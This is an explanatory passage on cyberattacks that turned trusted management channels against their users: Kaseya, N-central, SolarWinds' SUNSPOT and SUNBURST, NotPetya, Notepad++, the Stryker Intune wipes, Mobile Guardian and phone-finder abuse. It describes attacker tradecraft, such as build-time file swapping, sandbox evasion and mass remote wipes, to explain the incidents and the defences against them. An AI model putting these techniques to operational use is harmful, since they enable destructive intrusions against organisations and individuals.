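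This was a reasonable decision, though it turned out badly. An MSP that knew of the danger could have taken its server off the open internet, even without a patch. But a warning to thousands of MSPs would probably have reached criminals too, and the attack might have come sooner and hit more MSPs.

It is also hard to say whether Kaseya was too slow. Writing for DIVD two days after the attack, Gevers (2021) praised the company in *Kaseya Case Update 2* for asking the right questions and sharing its patches for testing, and said REvil had beaten them "in the final sprint". Sterk's later account is more critical of the product, blaming a serious design flaw in how VSA's client software proved its identity to the server and a lot of "technical debt", meaning old shortcuts in the code that nobody had gone back to fix. Such problems take longer to repair than a single faulty line of code.

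### Switching everything off

Kaseya learned of a possible attack at about 2 p.m. on 2 July. Within an hour it had shut down its hosted service, and it told customers to switch off their own VSA servers. The shutdown, which Breedijk calls "the nuclear option", left MSPs unable to manage their clients' computers remotely.

Kaseya could not switch off the self-hosted servers, so it had to persuade their owners to do it. DIVD scanned the internet for servers that were still running and gave Kaseya their addresses and customer numbers, and Kaseya's staff called the customers who hadn't responded. Over 48 hours of a holiday weekend, the number of reachable servers fell from over 2,200 to under 140, and to zero in the Netherlands.

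The shutdown order came too late for the first victims. Encryption had begun at 12:30, an hour and a half before Kaseya heard about the attack. By then the procedure was on the clients' computers with its timer set, and switching off the server could not withdraw it. Kaseya said that its quick response had "saved thousands" of businesses, but Huntress pointed out that no order given after 12:30 could have reduced the number of MSPs compromised in that attack. Closing the hosted service did not reduce the number either, because the attackers had not compromised it.

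The shutdown was more useful as protection against further infections. More than 2,000 other servers had the same flaw, and the patch did not come out for another nine days. Huntress had reproduced the attack by 6 July, so other criminals could probably have done so too. Switching off a compromised server may also have spared computers that had not yet downloaded the fake hot-fix, such as laptops that were turned off that Friday.

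Those computers were still at risk when the servers came back online. Some MSPs found remnants of the malicious procedure on their servers, and Huntress warned that queued jobs could encrypt more machines as soon as the connection returned. An erase command sent to a phone with a flat battery can likewise take effect once the phone reconnects. Kaseya supplied a script to clear the queue, which MSPs were supposed to run before reconnecting.

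Meanwhile, the clients had no remote maintenance. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021) advised those whose RMM service was down to install patches by hand again and to keep backups disconnected from their networks. The patch of 11 July took about ten minutes to install. Huntress tested it and found that it removed the download page and the two other pages the attackers had used, and that Huntress's own copy of the attack no longer worked.

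### RMM attacks since then

Criminals have kept using the method, though no RMM attack since has had as many confirmed victims. In 2025 attackers used an MSP's copy of SimpleHelp, another RMM product, to install DragonForce ransomware on its clients' computers, according to Sophos' *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers*. They also stole data, which the Kaseya attackers apparently did not do.

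In April 2026 attackers sent ransomware to three companies through a dental software firm's remote-support server. The next day, 78 businesses were isolated from the network after a break-in at an MSP, although Huntress' *Threat Advisory* (2026) reports further activity by the attackers at only four of them. The dental software firm and the MSP both used Bomgar, a remote-support product now sold by BeyondTrust. The attackers probably exploited a flaw that BeyondTrust had already fixed in February.

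The closest parallel to the Kaseya attack is an attack on N-central, an RMM product used by thousands of MSPs. On 31 July 2026 its maker, N-able, detected an intruder who was using an unknown flaw to get administrator access without logging in. According to N-able's *N‑central Security Update* (2026), the intruder used N-central's remote-control feature to connect to clients' computers, then installed tunnels that would keep the connection open even after N-able's customers locked the intruder out of the console.

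Microsoft believes that a criminal group linked to China probably used the flaw to spread a new kind of ransomware from 2 August, but it has not confirmed this (The Record, *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns*, 2026). N-able has said only that a "limited number" of customers were affected. Sophos' *N-able N-central exploitation results in RMM tool deployment* (2026) describes a single victim and reports no sign of widespread compromise. In the worst case with a published figure, one break-in reached nine client organisations, according to a Huntress finding cited by Beazley Security (2026).

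The numbers may be smaller partly because the August 2026 attackers were more selective. REvil's affiliates sent one job to everyone, while these intruders opened remote-control sessions on chosen machines, often domain controllers, the servers that manage a company's user accounts. This takes longer per victim but gives the attacker firmer control. N-able warned customers who had been slow to patch that intruders might have created their own accounts, which the patch would not remove.

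The hosted version of N-central had the flaw too, so moving to the vendor's cloud would not have prevented the attack, but it did speed up the repair. Huntress' *Rapid Response* (2026) found that just after midnight on 3 August, more than half of the cloud-hosted servers it could check among its partners and customers were still unpatched. By that afternoon almost all of them had the fix, while 28.6% of the self-hosted ones were still unpatched. Many small businesses would not have known whether they were affected. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, told them to ask their IT provider whether it used N-central.

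The first patch was incomplete, and N-able issued a second on 6 August. N-able released two more on 5 and 6 September for newly discovered flaws, after Huntress had begun investigating a break-in on a server that had all the earlier patches. Huntress suggested that MSPs at higher risk consider turning N-central off until they could protect it, but warned that doing so would leave them without central patching and remote access when they might need them most.

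Late on 8 November, a researcher published descriptions of 33 flaws in N-able's N-central, with code demonstrating how to exploit them, according to *N-able N-central Able2Shell* (Bailey, 2026). The next day N-able took its whole hosted service offline and told other customers to shut down their servers, as Kaseya had done in 2021. Unlike Kaseya, it had not been given three months to prepare. *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attacks began soon after the flaws were published. By 11 November N-able had fixed seven flaws, including those that an attacker could exploit without logging in.

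## How trusted software updates delivered attackers' code

The "hot-fix" that encrypted the Kaseya victims' computers came from captured MSP servers, not from Kaseya. Attackers who get inside the vendor can put their code into a genuine update. In 2020 Russian spies did this to SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages networks for large companies and much of the US government. About 18,000 customers downloaded the altered software. The spies used it against only about a hundred of them, and nobody raised the alarm for months. In 2017 Russian military intelligence used the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program to launch NotPetya, which ruined computers around the world within hours.

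### What a signature covers

Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit. A tool called a compiler translates it into a form a computer can run, and a build server then packages the result as an update. This process, called a build, runs automatically at large vendors.

The vendor then signs the package with its secret key. The signature covers a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so the check on the customer's computer fails if anyone has changed even one character since then.

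This protects an update on its way to the customer, but not during the build. The vendor's programmers review the source code and the customer's computer checks the finished package, but often nobody checks that the package came from that source code. The SolarWinds attackers took advantage of this missing check.

### One source file, swapped during the build

The attackers installed a program, which investigators later named SUNSPOT, on SolarWinds' build server. CrowdStrike, one of the security companies SolarWinds hired, describes how it worked in *SUNSPOT*. The program started whenever the server did and checked the running programs every second for Microsoft's build tool. When it found the tool running, it read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether the tool was building Orion.

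If SolarWinds' Orion software was being built, SUNSPOT backed up one source file and replaced it with an altered version before the compiler reached it. The altered file contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the customer's network, now known as SUNBURST. After the build finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

The attackers took care to avoid a failed build, which SolarWinds' developers would have investigated. SUNSPOT swapped the file only if the original had the expected fingerprint, so a developer's unexpected edit could not cause a mismatch. The attackers also suppressed the compiler's warnings about their own code. They also built in a way to stop SUNSPOT after it finished any swap in progress.

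The company's stored source code never changed, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, so a developer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered build as usual. The attackers therefore didn't need to steal a signing key, whereas the Kaseya attackers had needed a certificate in another company's name, probably a stolen one. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became SolarWinds' chief executive in January 2021, admitted to a US Senate committee that the company's code-signing practices "have proven to be inadequate". In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), he promised several independent builds of each product, which would force an attacker to alter all of them in the same way.

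### From the first break-in to the discovery

SolarWinds first dated the break-in to 4 September 2019, as KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported. By May 2021 it had found evidence that the attackers were inside at least nine months before October 2019, or since about January. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the US Congress's audit office, also gives January 2019. SolarWinds never established how the attackers got in, but it thought the most likely explanations were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email.

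In October 2019 the attackers tested whether they could insert code into an Orion build. The altered version went out to customers, and apparently nobody noticed. On 20 February 2020 the attackers began inserting SUNBURST, and SolarWinds released three infected versions of Orion between March and June.

The attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' build systems in June, six months before anyone discovered it. They may have decided they had enough victims and that staying longer would increase the risk. But customers who had installed an infected version still had the backdoor.

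The security company FireEye found SUNBURST while investigating a breach of its own network and made it public on 13 December 2020. In April 2021 the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) expresses "high confidence" in this attribution.

### From 18,000 customers to about a hundred

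Orion's administrators downloaded and installed the infected updates themselves. SUNBURST then did nothing for 12 to 14 days. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes the checks it ran next. SUNBURST shut down if the computer did not belong to an organisation's network, or if the network's name suggested a test laboratory or SolarWinds itself. If it found certain tools for analysing malware, it paused and tried again later.

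If the computer passed these checks, SUNBURST used DNS, the internet's address system, to look up a web address that contained the name of the victim's network in encoded form. The attackers ran the server that answered the lookup, so they could read the name and decide whether they were interested. They replied with an ordinary-looking numeric address. The range it fell into determined whether SUNBURST kept waiting, switched itself off permanently, or prepared to contact a second server for detailed instructions.

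Most copies never reached the second server. In January 2021 the US agencies investigating the attack estimated that about 18,000 customers were affected. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) adds that the attackers went on to compromise the systems of "a much smaller number", including fewer than ten US government agencies. In February, Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, said that nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised, in a briefing transcribed in Roll Call's *Press Briefing* (2021).

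In May SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. This is slightly below Neuberger's total, perhaps because the attackers also got into some organisations by other routes. Ramakrishna told the Senate that SolarWinds was one of many suppliers they had used, and perhaps not the most important.

The figures of 18,000 and 100 are both correct but measure different things. SolarWinds counted 18,000 customers who downloaded an infected version, including some who never installed it and others whose Orion server had no internet connection, so SUNBURST could not receive instructions. The company complained that journalists had reported this figure as the number of victims. The attackers chose to exploit about 100 of these customers, or roughly one in 180, but 18,000 is the better measure of the reach of a vendor's update channel.

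The number of organisations may also understate the damage. Neuberger said many of the companies were technology firms whose products could be used to launch further intrusions. SolarWinds still owned N-able, whose products, including N-central, would also have been attractive to attackers, but it did not find SUNBURST in any of them.

### Why a spying operation belongs here

The SolarWinds hackers were spies who read emails and copied files. They did not set out to disable their victims' systems, and their malware, SUNBURST, switched off some security programs only to avoid detection. Insurance Journal's *Russian Spy Agency SVR Responsible for SolarWinds Hack* (2021) mentions that some national security experts saw the hack as traditional spying of a kind that governments often do. Neuberger disagreed and called it "more than an isolated case of espionage" because of its scale.

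The scale matters because the attackers could have used the same access for destruction. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) lists the commands that SUNBURST accepted, which included writing and deleting files, starting programs, changing system settings and rebooting the computer. These commands are enough to install and run a wiper. The White House wrote that the SVR could "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems, but did not explain how it got this number.

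It is unclear how much damage a destructive attack would have done. SUNBURST ran on Orion servers, so a wiper would first have destroyed customers' monitoring systems, not their laptops or databases. Ramakrishna pointed out that the attackers would have had to get past firewalls and other defences to go further. But federal agencies also used Orion to manage their network equipment, and an attacker who controlled the server might have been able to misconfigure that equipment.

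The figure of 16,000 may be too low in one respect. Servers without an internet connection were safe from SUNBURST because spies need to send commands and receive stolen data. If the attackers had put a wiper in the update, set to run on a date written into its code, it would have worked on the disconnected servers too, because it would not have needed a connection.

The spies would have had to give up their secrecy to do this, and they had gone to unusual lengths to protect it. SUNBURST disguised its messages as normal Orion traffic and hid its data in Orion's own settings file. The attackers usually worked from internet addresses in the victim's own country, and they often removed the backdoor once they had passwords to log in normally. FireEye called their operational security some of the best it had seen. Each additional victim would have given another security team a chance to find them,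 and a wiper would have exposed the whole operation on its first day.

### How SUNBURST was turned off

Within days of the discovery, defenders used the attackers' own controls to shut down copies of SUNBURST. All copies looked up addresses under a single web domain. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, the company where the domain was registered, to take it over, which let them answer the lookups themselves. Computer Weekly reported that they made every lookup return a numeric address from one of the ranges that made SUNBURST switch off. A copy that received this answer changed a setting on its computer and would not run again unless someone changed the setting back.

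The attackers had built this off switch for their own use. Eckels and colleagues think the attackers may have used it on organisations that did not interest them or where they had finished their work. SUNBURST could not check who was answering its lookups, so when the attackers lost control of the domain, it responded to the new owners' commands just as it had to the SVR's. The managed iPhone and the modem in earlier examples at least check that a command comes from the right server.

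The takeover worked only on copies of SUNBURST that were still looking up the domain, and it came too late for the most important victims. FireEye warned that in the intrusions it had seen, the attackers had quickly set up other ways in, which the off switch did not affect. Attackers could therefore still have access to a network after its copy of SUNBURST was disabled.

The US government did not rely on it either. On 14 December CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected Orion products. The agencies lost their monitoring software while they were investigating who was on their networks. Kaseya's customers faced a similar choice seven months later.

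### NotPetya

In 2017, a large share of the firms doing business in Ukraine used M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for preparing accounts and filing taxes. Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the security company ESET, found a backdoor in three of its updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June of that year. The backdoor sent and received its messages through M.E.Doc's normal update checks, so the traffic went to the vendor's real server. It also collected each company's official registration number, so the attackers could identify whose computer they were on.

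For ten weeks this looked like a spying operation. On 27 June, the day before a Ukrainian public holiday, the attackers used the backdoor to install NotPetya, a wiper made to look like ransomware. It encrypted each computer's files and the data needed to start it, then displayed a ransom demand. Victims could not get their files back by paying, because the "installation ID" they were told to send was random and could not be used to recover a key.

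Unlike SUNBURST, NotPetya was a worm, meaning that it spread by itself from the computers that had received the update to others. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017, and it stole passwords from memory to get into patched computers. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

Greenberg also traced the infection of the Danish shipping company Maersk to a single computer in Odesa, on which a finance executive had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. M.E.Doc's server could command one Maersk computer, and the worm spread from there through Maersk's own network, so the number of computers an update channel reaches is a poor guide to damage on this scale.

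The usual estimate of the total damage is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg. The White House did not publish the calculation, but individual companies' figures are easier to trace. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and FedEx, which owned the delivery company TNT Express, put its losses at about $400 million. The drug maker Merck reported losses of $870 million and later sought about $1.4 billion from its insurers. Even with the higher figure for Merck, the three companies' losses total only about $2.1 billion. The rest would have to come from a very large number of other victims, which is possible but hard to check.

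In February 2018 the United States and the United Kingdom blamed the Russian military for the attack. The Trump administration identified Russia's military intelligence services as the source, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

### Stealth, speed and aim

Both attacks began with the attackers breaking into a vendor, hiding a backdoor in its real updates and learning which organisations had installed it. The M.E.Doc attackers then gave up their access in a single day, while the SVR kept using its access until FireEye found it. NotPetya is the best evidence that a hidden backdoor in an update channel can be used for destruction without warning, because a customer who had found the M.E.Doc backdoor in May could not have known what it was for.

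SUNBURST moved slowly enough for defenders to limit the damage. It waited about two weeks on each computer before contacting its operators, who then worked through their chosen victims by hand. This gave investigators time to take over the domain it contacted and protect some of the customers the attackers had not yet exploited. Taking over a domain would not have stopped NotPetya, because it needed no further instructions once running. Mistakes can also spread too fast to recall. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers.

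The SVR wanted information from particular organisations, so infecting the other 17,900 customers was of little use to it. NotPetya's creators were apparently trying to hurt Ukraine's economy, but the worm also hit hospitals in the United States and the Russian oil company Rosneft. The attackers had registration numbers that would have let them target individual Ukrainian companies, but the program they released didn't use them. It isn't clear whether they expected the damage to spread so far or didn't care.

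Delaying all updates would have been a poor general defence. Customers who put off updating Orion in the spring of 2020 escaped SUNBURST, but companies that had put off Microsoft's patch in the spring of 2017 were easier targets for NotPetya.

### A text editor's updates in 2025

Attackers can sometimes deliver malicious code through updates without breaking into the system that builds the software. Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers and IT administrators. In February 2026 its developer, Don Ho, disclosed that attackers had broken into the company that hosted its website. From June 2025, they redirected update requests from selected users to their own servers, which supplied a malicious installer. Other users received the normal update, and the attackers never altered the code of Notepad++.

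The attackers lost access to the hosting server in September but still had stolen passwords that let them redirect requests until December. Researchers believe the attackers worked for the Chinese state. Like the SVR, they used a widely installed program to reach a few targets and stayed hidden for about half a year.

The attack worked because older versions of Notepad++ did not properly check the installer they downloaded. In December 2025 Ho released a version that verifies the installer's certificate and signature. This should stop the same kind of attack, since the attackers did not have his signing key. The check would not have protected SolarWinds' customers, because their infected updates had a genuine signature.

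## How remote-wipe and device-lock features are turned against their owners

Phones and laptops come with functions for locking and erasing them remotely, so someone who controls an MDM console can often disable them without installing their own code, which the SolarWinds and NotPetya attackers had to do. In March 2026, attackers used these functions against Stryker, an American maker of surgical and hospital equipment. They erased tens of thousands of its devices within hours, and the company could not make its products for almost three weeks.

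### What a lock or a wipe does

An ordinary remote lock only turns off a phone's screen, and anyone who knows the passcode can unlock the phone. A lock does more harm if the sender can set a new code, as on a Mac, or put the phone into a "lost mode" that only the management console can end. The data stays intact, so a criminal can demand money to unlock the device.

A wipe, or factory reset, removes the user's files, accounts, settings and apps. Recent phones encrypt their storage, so a wipe only has to destroy the encryption key, which takes moments and makes the old data permanently unreadable. An attacker who wants a ransom therefore gains little from a wipe unless they stole a copy of the data first.

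Unlike a wiped Viasat modem, a remotely wiped device keeps the software it needs to start, and it shows the same setup screens as a new one. Files in cloud storage and backups survive. If the employer has registered the device with Apple's or Microsoft's automatic enrolment service, it rejoins the company's management system during setup. This speeds up recovery, but only once the company regains control of its management console.

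The owner of a wiped laptop can set it up again, so an expert quoted by Assured (2026) exaggerated when he said after the Stryker attack that every wiped device was "now a brick". His larger point was that a company has to set up its whole fleet again, site by site, with employees carrying their devices to regional hubs. He thought a very large company could take weeks to stabilise its core operations and months to recover fully.

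Administrators can usually choose to remove only the company's apps and data from an employee's own phone rather than wipe the whole device. But someone who steals an administrator's account can choose the full wipe. The employee is safe only if the company enrolled the phone in a way that gives the console no control over its private contents, such as Android's separate "work profile".

A wipe sent from a captured console, like other commands sent from it, gives security software little to detect. The wipe also deletes that software and the device's own logs. The best evidence is in the management service's audit log, which lists the commands and the accounts that issued them. The log can help prevent damage only if someone is reading it at the time.

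### From one administrator account to 80,000 devices

*Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) summarises the most detailed account of the attack, which an anonymous source gave to the news site BleepingComputer. The source said the attackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new one with the role of Global Administrator, the most powerful in a Microsoft tenant. They then used Intune's wipe command to erase nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC on 11 March.

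Krebs on Security (2026) had reported on the day of the attack, also from an anonymous source, that the attackers appeared to have used Intune's remote wipe. Several people on Reddit who claimed to work for Stryker wrote that they had been told to uninstall Intune urgently. In statements to customers, Stryker more vaguely described a disruption to its "Microsoft environment".

The new account would have been useful even to attackers who already had an administrator's password, because it would still have worked if Stryker had noticed the first break-in and reset that password. A Global Administrator also controls far more than Intune, including the service employees use to log in. Staff told reporters they had seen the attackers' logo on the company's login page before their devices were wiped, which fits this level of access.

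How the attackers got the first account isn't publicly known. Researchers cited in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) thought the attackers had probably stolen a password or found a way to raise the privileges of a lesser account.

Erasing 80,000 devices in three hours means erasing more than 400 a minute. Intune's bulk action handles at most 100 devices at a time, so an administrator using it would have had to submit a new batch every 13 or 14 seconds. The attackers therefore probably used a script. McCann also mentions a finding by the security company Halcyon that the attackers sent encoded commands of a kind Intune normally uses, but this doesn't establish exactly how they triggered the wipes.

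The timing helped the attackers, because it was between 1 and 4 a.m. in Michigan, where Stryker has its headquarters. Employees in Ireland were getting up, and those in India and Australia were at work or had just finished. The first news reports came from Ireland.

### How many devices, and whose

The attackers claimed to have erased more than 200,000 "systems, servers and mobile devices" and to have shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries. Krebs on Security noted that Stryker's website listed employees in only 61 countries, so the attackers were either exaggerating or counting something else. Stryker has 56,000 employees, so 200,000 devices would be between three and four per person. That is conceivable if the total includes servers and other equipment. Nobody outside the group has confirmed the 200,000 figure, though several later reports repeat it as fact.

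Seven weeks after the attack, Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that customers had been sympathetic about "having 40,000 laptops wiped", according to the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He also mentioned people's phones but didn't say how many. His figure is compatible with BleepingComputer's total of 80,000 devices if the other 40,000 or so were mostly phones and tablets. Of the published totals, 80,000 is the most plausible, though it still depends on one unnamed source.

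Some of the wiped phones belonged to employees. An Irish employee told the Irish Examiner that "anyone with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had their devices wiped". Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* quotes a post by an employee in Australia who reported losing all personal data from "personal devices that were enrolled". The second description is probably more accurate. Reading work email on a phone is not enough to let an employer erase the phone, but many companies require employees to enrol their phones before they can use the email app. Employees who accepted that condition may not have realised that anyone who got into the management console could then delete their family photos.

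The same employee was locked out of many accounts because the login codes had been on the wiped phone. Stryker's recovery would also have been harder if its IT staff lost their phones in the same way. Other employees were told to remove Intune and several work apps from their own devices. That was sensible advice for anyone whose phone had been off during the attack, since a wipe command could still have been pending.

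The attackers took over Stryker's tenant, and McCann reports that analysts found no breach of Intune itself. The attackers could therefore command Stryker's devices but not those of Microsoft's other customers, and Microsoft had no faulty code to repair. Stryker was responsible for switching on the protections that might have helped, such as requiring a second administrator to approve a wipe. CISA likewise addressed its advice after the attack to the companies that use software like Intune.

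### From "no malware" to a malicious file

On 12 March Stryker said that it had detected no malware or ransomware and that the incident was contained to its internal Microsoft environment. On 15 March it repeated that there was "no evidence of malware deployed to our systems". The attack soon became a standard example of a mass wipe that needed no malware.

Stryker corrected this on 23 March. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) reported that investigators from Stryker and Unit 42, the incident response team of security firm Palo Alto Networks, had found that the attackers "used a malicious file to run commands" that hid their activity. The file could not spread to other machines. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US financial regulator the same day, Stryker also widened its description of the damage, saying the attack had disrupted its corporate network, "including but not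 limited to the Microsoft environment".

The correction is consistent with the reports about Intune, because Stryker said the file concealed the attackers and did not say it had erased anything. Cybersecurity Dive later wrote that the incident "resulted from" the file, which goes further than Stryker did. But the correction weakens the claim that security software had nothing to find, because at least one malicious file was in Stryker's systems before the wipes. A scanner or an alert analyst might have caught it, even if the wipe commands looked normal.

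The attackers who hit Stryker may have used more than Intune. Employees wrote on Reddit that many servers had been wiped and that those in the data centre were inaccessible. Intune manages phones and PCs, and companies normally run their servers with other tools. If the posts are right, the attackers must have had another way to reach the servers, but Stryker has not published a technical account that would settle this.

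The attackers also claimed to have copied 50 terabytes of data. McCann reports that Stryker's investigators had found no indication of this by mid-March, but The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* describes the group posting information stolen from the company. According to HIPAA Journal, eight current and former employees sued Stryker over their personal information but withdrew the case after the company argued that they had no standing. The lawsuit therefore did not settle whether anyone took the data.

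### Orders, factories and hospitals

Stryker's electronic ordering, manufacturing and shipping went down. Sales representatives took orders by hand where they could, and the UK's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system. Stryker postponed some operations planned for the week of 16 March because it could not ship the custom-made implants.

Stryker's medical products kept working. The company said that its beds, defibrillators and surgical robots did not depend on the affected network, and that several of its hospital services ran in separate Amazon and Google clouds. The damage was limited to equipment that the captured console managed, as it was at Viasat, where the modems of aviation and government customers stayed online.

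The separation was not complete, though, because one of the hospital services, Vocera Ease, used Microsoft's Entra ID to check who was logging in. Stryker said the attack had not affected this component, but did not specify whether it belonged to the same tenant. If it did, the attackers' Global Administrator account could perhaps have interfered with logins to a service running in another company's cloud.

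Hospitals could not tell at first which Stryker systems were safe, and some disconnected from the company as a precaution. US prosecutors wrote in court papers quoted by The Record that the attack had interfered with emergency care in Maryland "in some cases". Clinicians there had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions. The system involved was probably LIFENET, which sends patients' heart readings from ambulances to hospitals. Stryker said LIFENET was working normally but that some hospitals and software vendors might have paused their connections to it. If so, a reasonable precaution disrupted emergency care in Maryland even though the attack had not reached LIFENET.

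Whooley (2026) reports in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* that most factories were running again by late March. On 9 April, Stryker announced in its *Form 8-K/A* (2026) that it was fully operational and that the attack had had a material impact on its first quarter. Lobo said that Stryker "couldn't make product for almost 3 weeks", and in July he spoke of "almost an entire month".

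MedTech Dive reported that Stryker's sales grew by 2.6% to $6 billion in the first quarter, after growing by at least 10% in every quarter of 2025. Stryker did not say how much of the slowdown was due to the attack. An RBC Capital Markets analyst put organic sales, which exclude acquisitions and currency effects, about $317 million below analysts' expectations. Stryker (2026) reported that adjusted earnings fell 8.5% to $2.60 a share, but tariffs and higher interest costs contributed to the fall.

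Much of this money came in late. Hospitals keep a stock of Stryker's hip and knee implants on site, so many operations went ahead, and the company recorded the sales once its systems were back. Stryker had more trouble catching up on beds and other equipment that it makes to order. It also lost some urgent cases when its sales representatives could not get into hospitals, though Lobo could not think of a customer who had left.

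Stryker's second-quarter revenue rose by more than 9%, and the company narrowed its growth forecast for the year to between 8.3% and 9.3%, close to the middle of its forecast from before the attack. More than four months after the attack, which took three hours, it was still paying for repairs to its IT systems, MedTech Dive reported, and had a "tremendous number" of bed orders to fill. Lobo expected the backlog to be manageable by the end of September.

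### Handala

Handala, a group that presents itself as pro-Palestinian activists, claimed responsibility on the day of the attack. Palo Alto Networks says Handala first appeared in late 2023 and considers it one of several online identities of Void Manticore, a group affiliated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security.

The US government supported this on 19 March, when it seized four websites that it said the ministry had used. The Justice Department said the ministry had used one of them to claim credit for a "destructive malware attack" on an American medical technology company, which it did not name. The statement is stronger evidence of who ran the website than of who broke into Stryker. But the ministry would have had little need to claim credit for someone else's attack, and the logo on Stryker's login pages indicates that the people making the claim had been inside the company's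 systems.

The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran eleven days earlier. Handala called the attack retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the war, which killed at least 175 people, most of them children. It also called Stryker a "Zionist-rooted corporation", perhaps because Stryker had bought an Israeli company in 2019. Zero Day mentions two other possible reasons, that Stryker sells medical equipment to the US military and that it shares its name with an American armoured vehicle it does not make.

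Iranian hackers had carried out mass wipes before. In 2012 they erased more than 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco with Shamoon, malware that someone had to write and spread through the company's network. According to press figures, the attackers at Stryker erased more than twice as many devices with a command that the company's IT department used for lost phones.

### Pupils' tablets in Singapore

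Stryker lost control of its own tenant, but an intruder can also break into the vendor that supplies the management software. Mobile Guardian, a British company, made a mobile device management (MDM) product that let schools and parents restrict what children could do on their tablets and laptops. On 4 August 2024 someone gained unauthorised access to its platform, removed devices from its management and wiped them. The company said the attack affected customers in North America, Europe and Singapore, but only a small percentage of their devices.

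Singapore's Ministry of Education found that an intruder had wiped the devices of about 13,000 pupils at 26 secondary schools. Some pupils lost notes they had not backed up, a few weeks before important exams. The intruder had entered through the vendor's platform, not through any lapse by the schools, so better passwords for their own administrators would not have helped.

In May 2024, a pupil had told the ministry about a flaw in that platform that he said let an ordinary user gain administrator powers. The ministry later said that the vendor had already fixed it. No one has shown that the August intruder used the same flaw or a related one.

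After the attack, the ministry removed Mobile Guardian from all pupils' devices. Because the ministry did not control the platform, this was the only way to be sure that no more wipe commands would arrive. Schools and parents then had to do without the restrictions the product had enforced.

### One person's phone at a time

Google's Find Hub and Apple's Find My are small management consoles that let account holders locate, lock or erase a lost phone from any web browser. Each account controls only a handful of devices, but the owner's password is often its only protection.

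The South Korean security company Genians described in November 2025 how hackers linked to North Korea had used Find Hub against people in South Korea. The hackers infected a victim's PC with malware sent over the messaging app KakaoTalk and stole the victim's Google password. They then used Find Hub to locate the victim's phone and reset it when the victim was away from the PC.

The hackers used the KakaoTalk account still open on the PC to send malware to the victim's friends and contacts. Because the phone had been wiped, the victim could not see their replies or easily warn them. One victim was a counsellor who worked with young North Korean defectors, so the counsellor's contacts had good reason to trust the messages. Google said the hackers had not exploited any flaw in Android or Find Hub.

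In an earlier case, in May 2014, iPhone, iPad and Mac owners, mostly in Australia, found their devices locked. A message said that someone named Oleg Pliss had hacked them and demanded a payment, typically $50 or $100. The attackers had logged in to the victims' Apple accounts and locked the devices with the lost mode in Find My iPhone. Apple said that its iCloud service had not been breached. The attackers had probably tried passwords stolen from other websites, though this was never confirmed.

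iPhone owners who had already set a passcode could simply type it in, because lost mode did not replace an existing code. Those who had never set one were locked out by the code the attackers had chosen, and many had to erase the phone and restore it from a backup. The people who had protected their phones against thieves had, without knowing it, also protected them against this use of an anti-theft function.

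### Where the stolen authority sat

In all four cases, the attackers used stolen authority to send genuine commands, which the devices carried out. Whose authority they stole varied, and this determined how many devices they could reach and who could have stopped them. Stryker could have protected its administrators' accounts more strictly. The schools in Singapore depended on Mobile Guardian to protect administrator accounts, and could only choose whether to keep using it. The phone owners were responsible for their own passwords, which the attackers had to steal from each victim separately.

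Personal accounts are also the hardest to protect with a second login step, because the login codes often go to the phone that has been lost. If Apple or Google always required a code, some owners could not lock a lost or stolen phone in time. Companies have less reason to skip this step, because they can give their few administrators security keys that do not depend on the phones they manage.

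## How attackers talk their way into vendors' admin and support consoles

The Stryker employee who lost their login codes when their phone was wiped would normally have called the IT help desk. Help desk staff must be able to reset a password or register a new phone for someone who has lost the usual proof of identity. An attacker who talks them into doing this, or takes over their console, can get into other people's accounts without finding a software flaw.

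### Why support staff have so much access

A vendor's support staff may be able to reset logins for people at thousands of other companies, while a company's own help desk can usually reset only its employees' logins. Many companies use Okta to log their employees in. Okta (2022) said its support engineers could help customers' users reset passwords and second login steps, though they could not see the passwords. Support staff at Verkada, which makes security cameras, could open a customer's live video to help with a technical problem. BeyondTrust's Remote Support product lets a technician control a computer remotely.

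Vendors often give this access to outsiders too, because other firms provide some of their support staff. Support work also rewards speed. In *The help desk is becoming the new intrusion broker*, the security blogger Wes (2026) warns that a help desk focused only on closing requests quickly may give a convincing caller lasting access.

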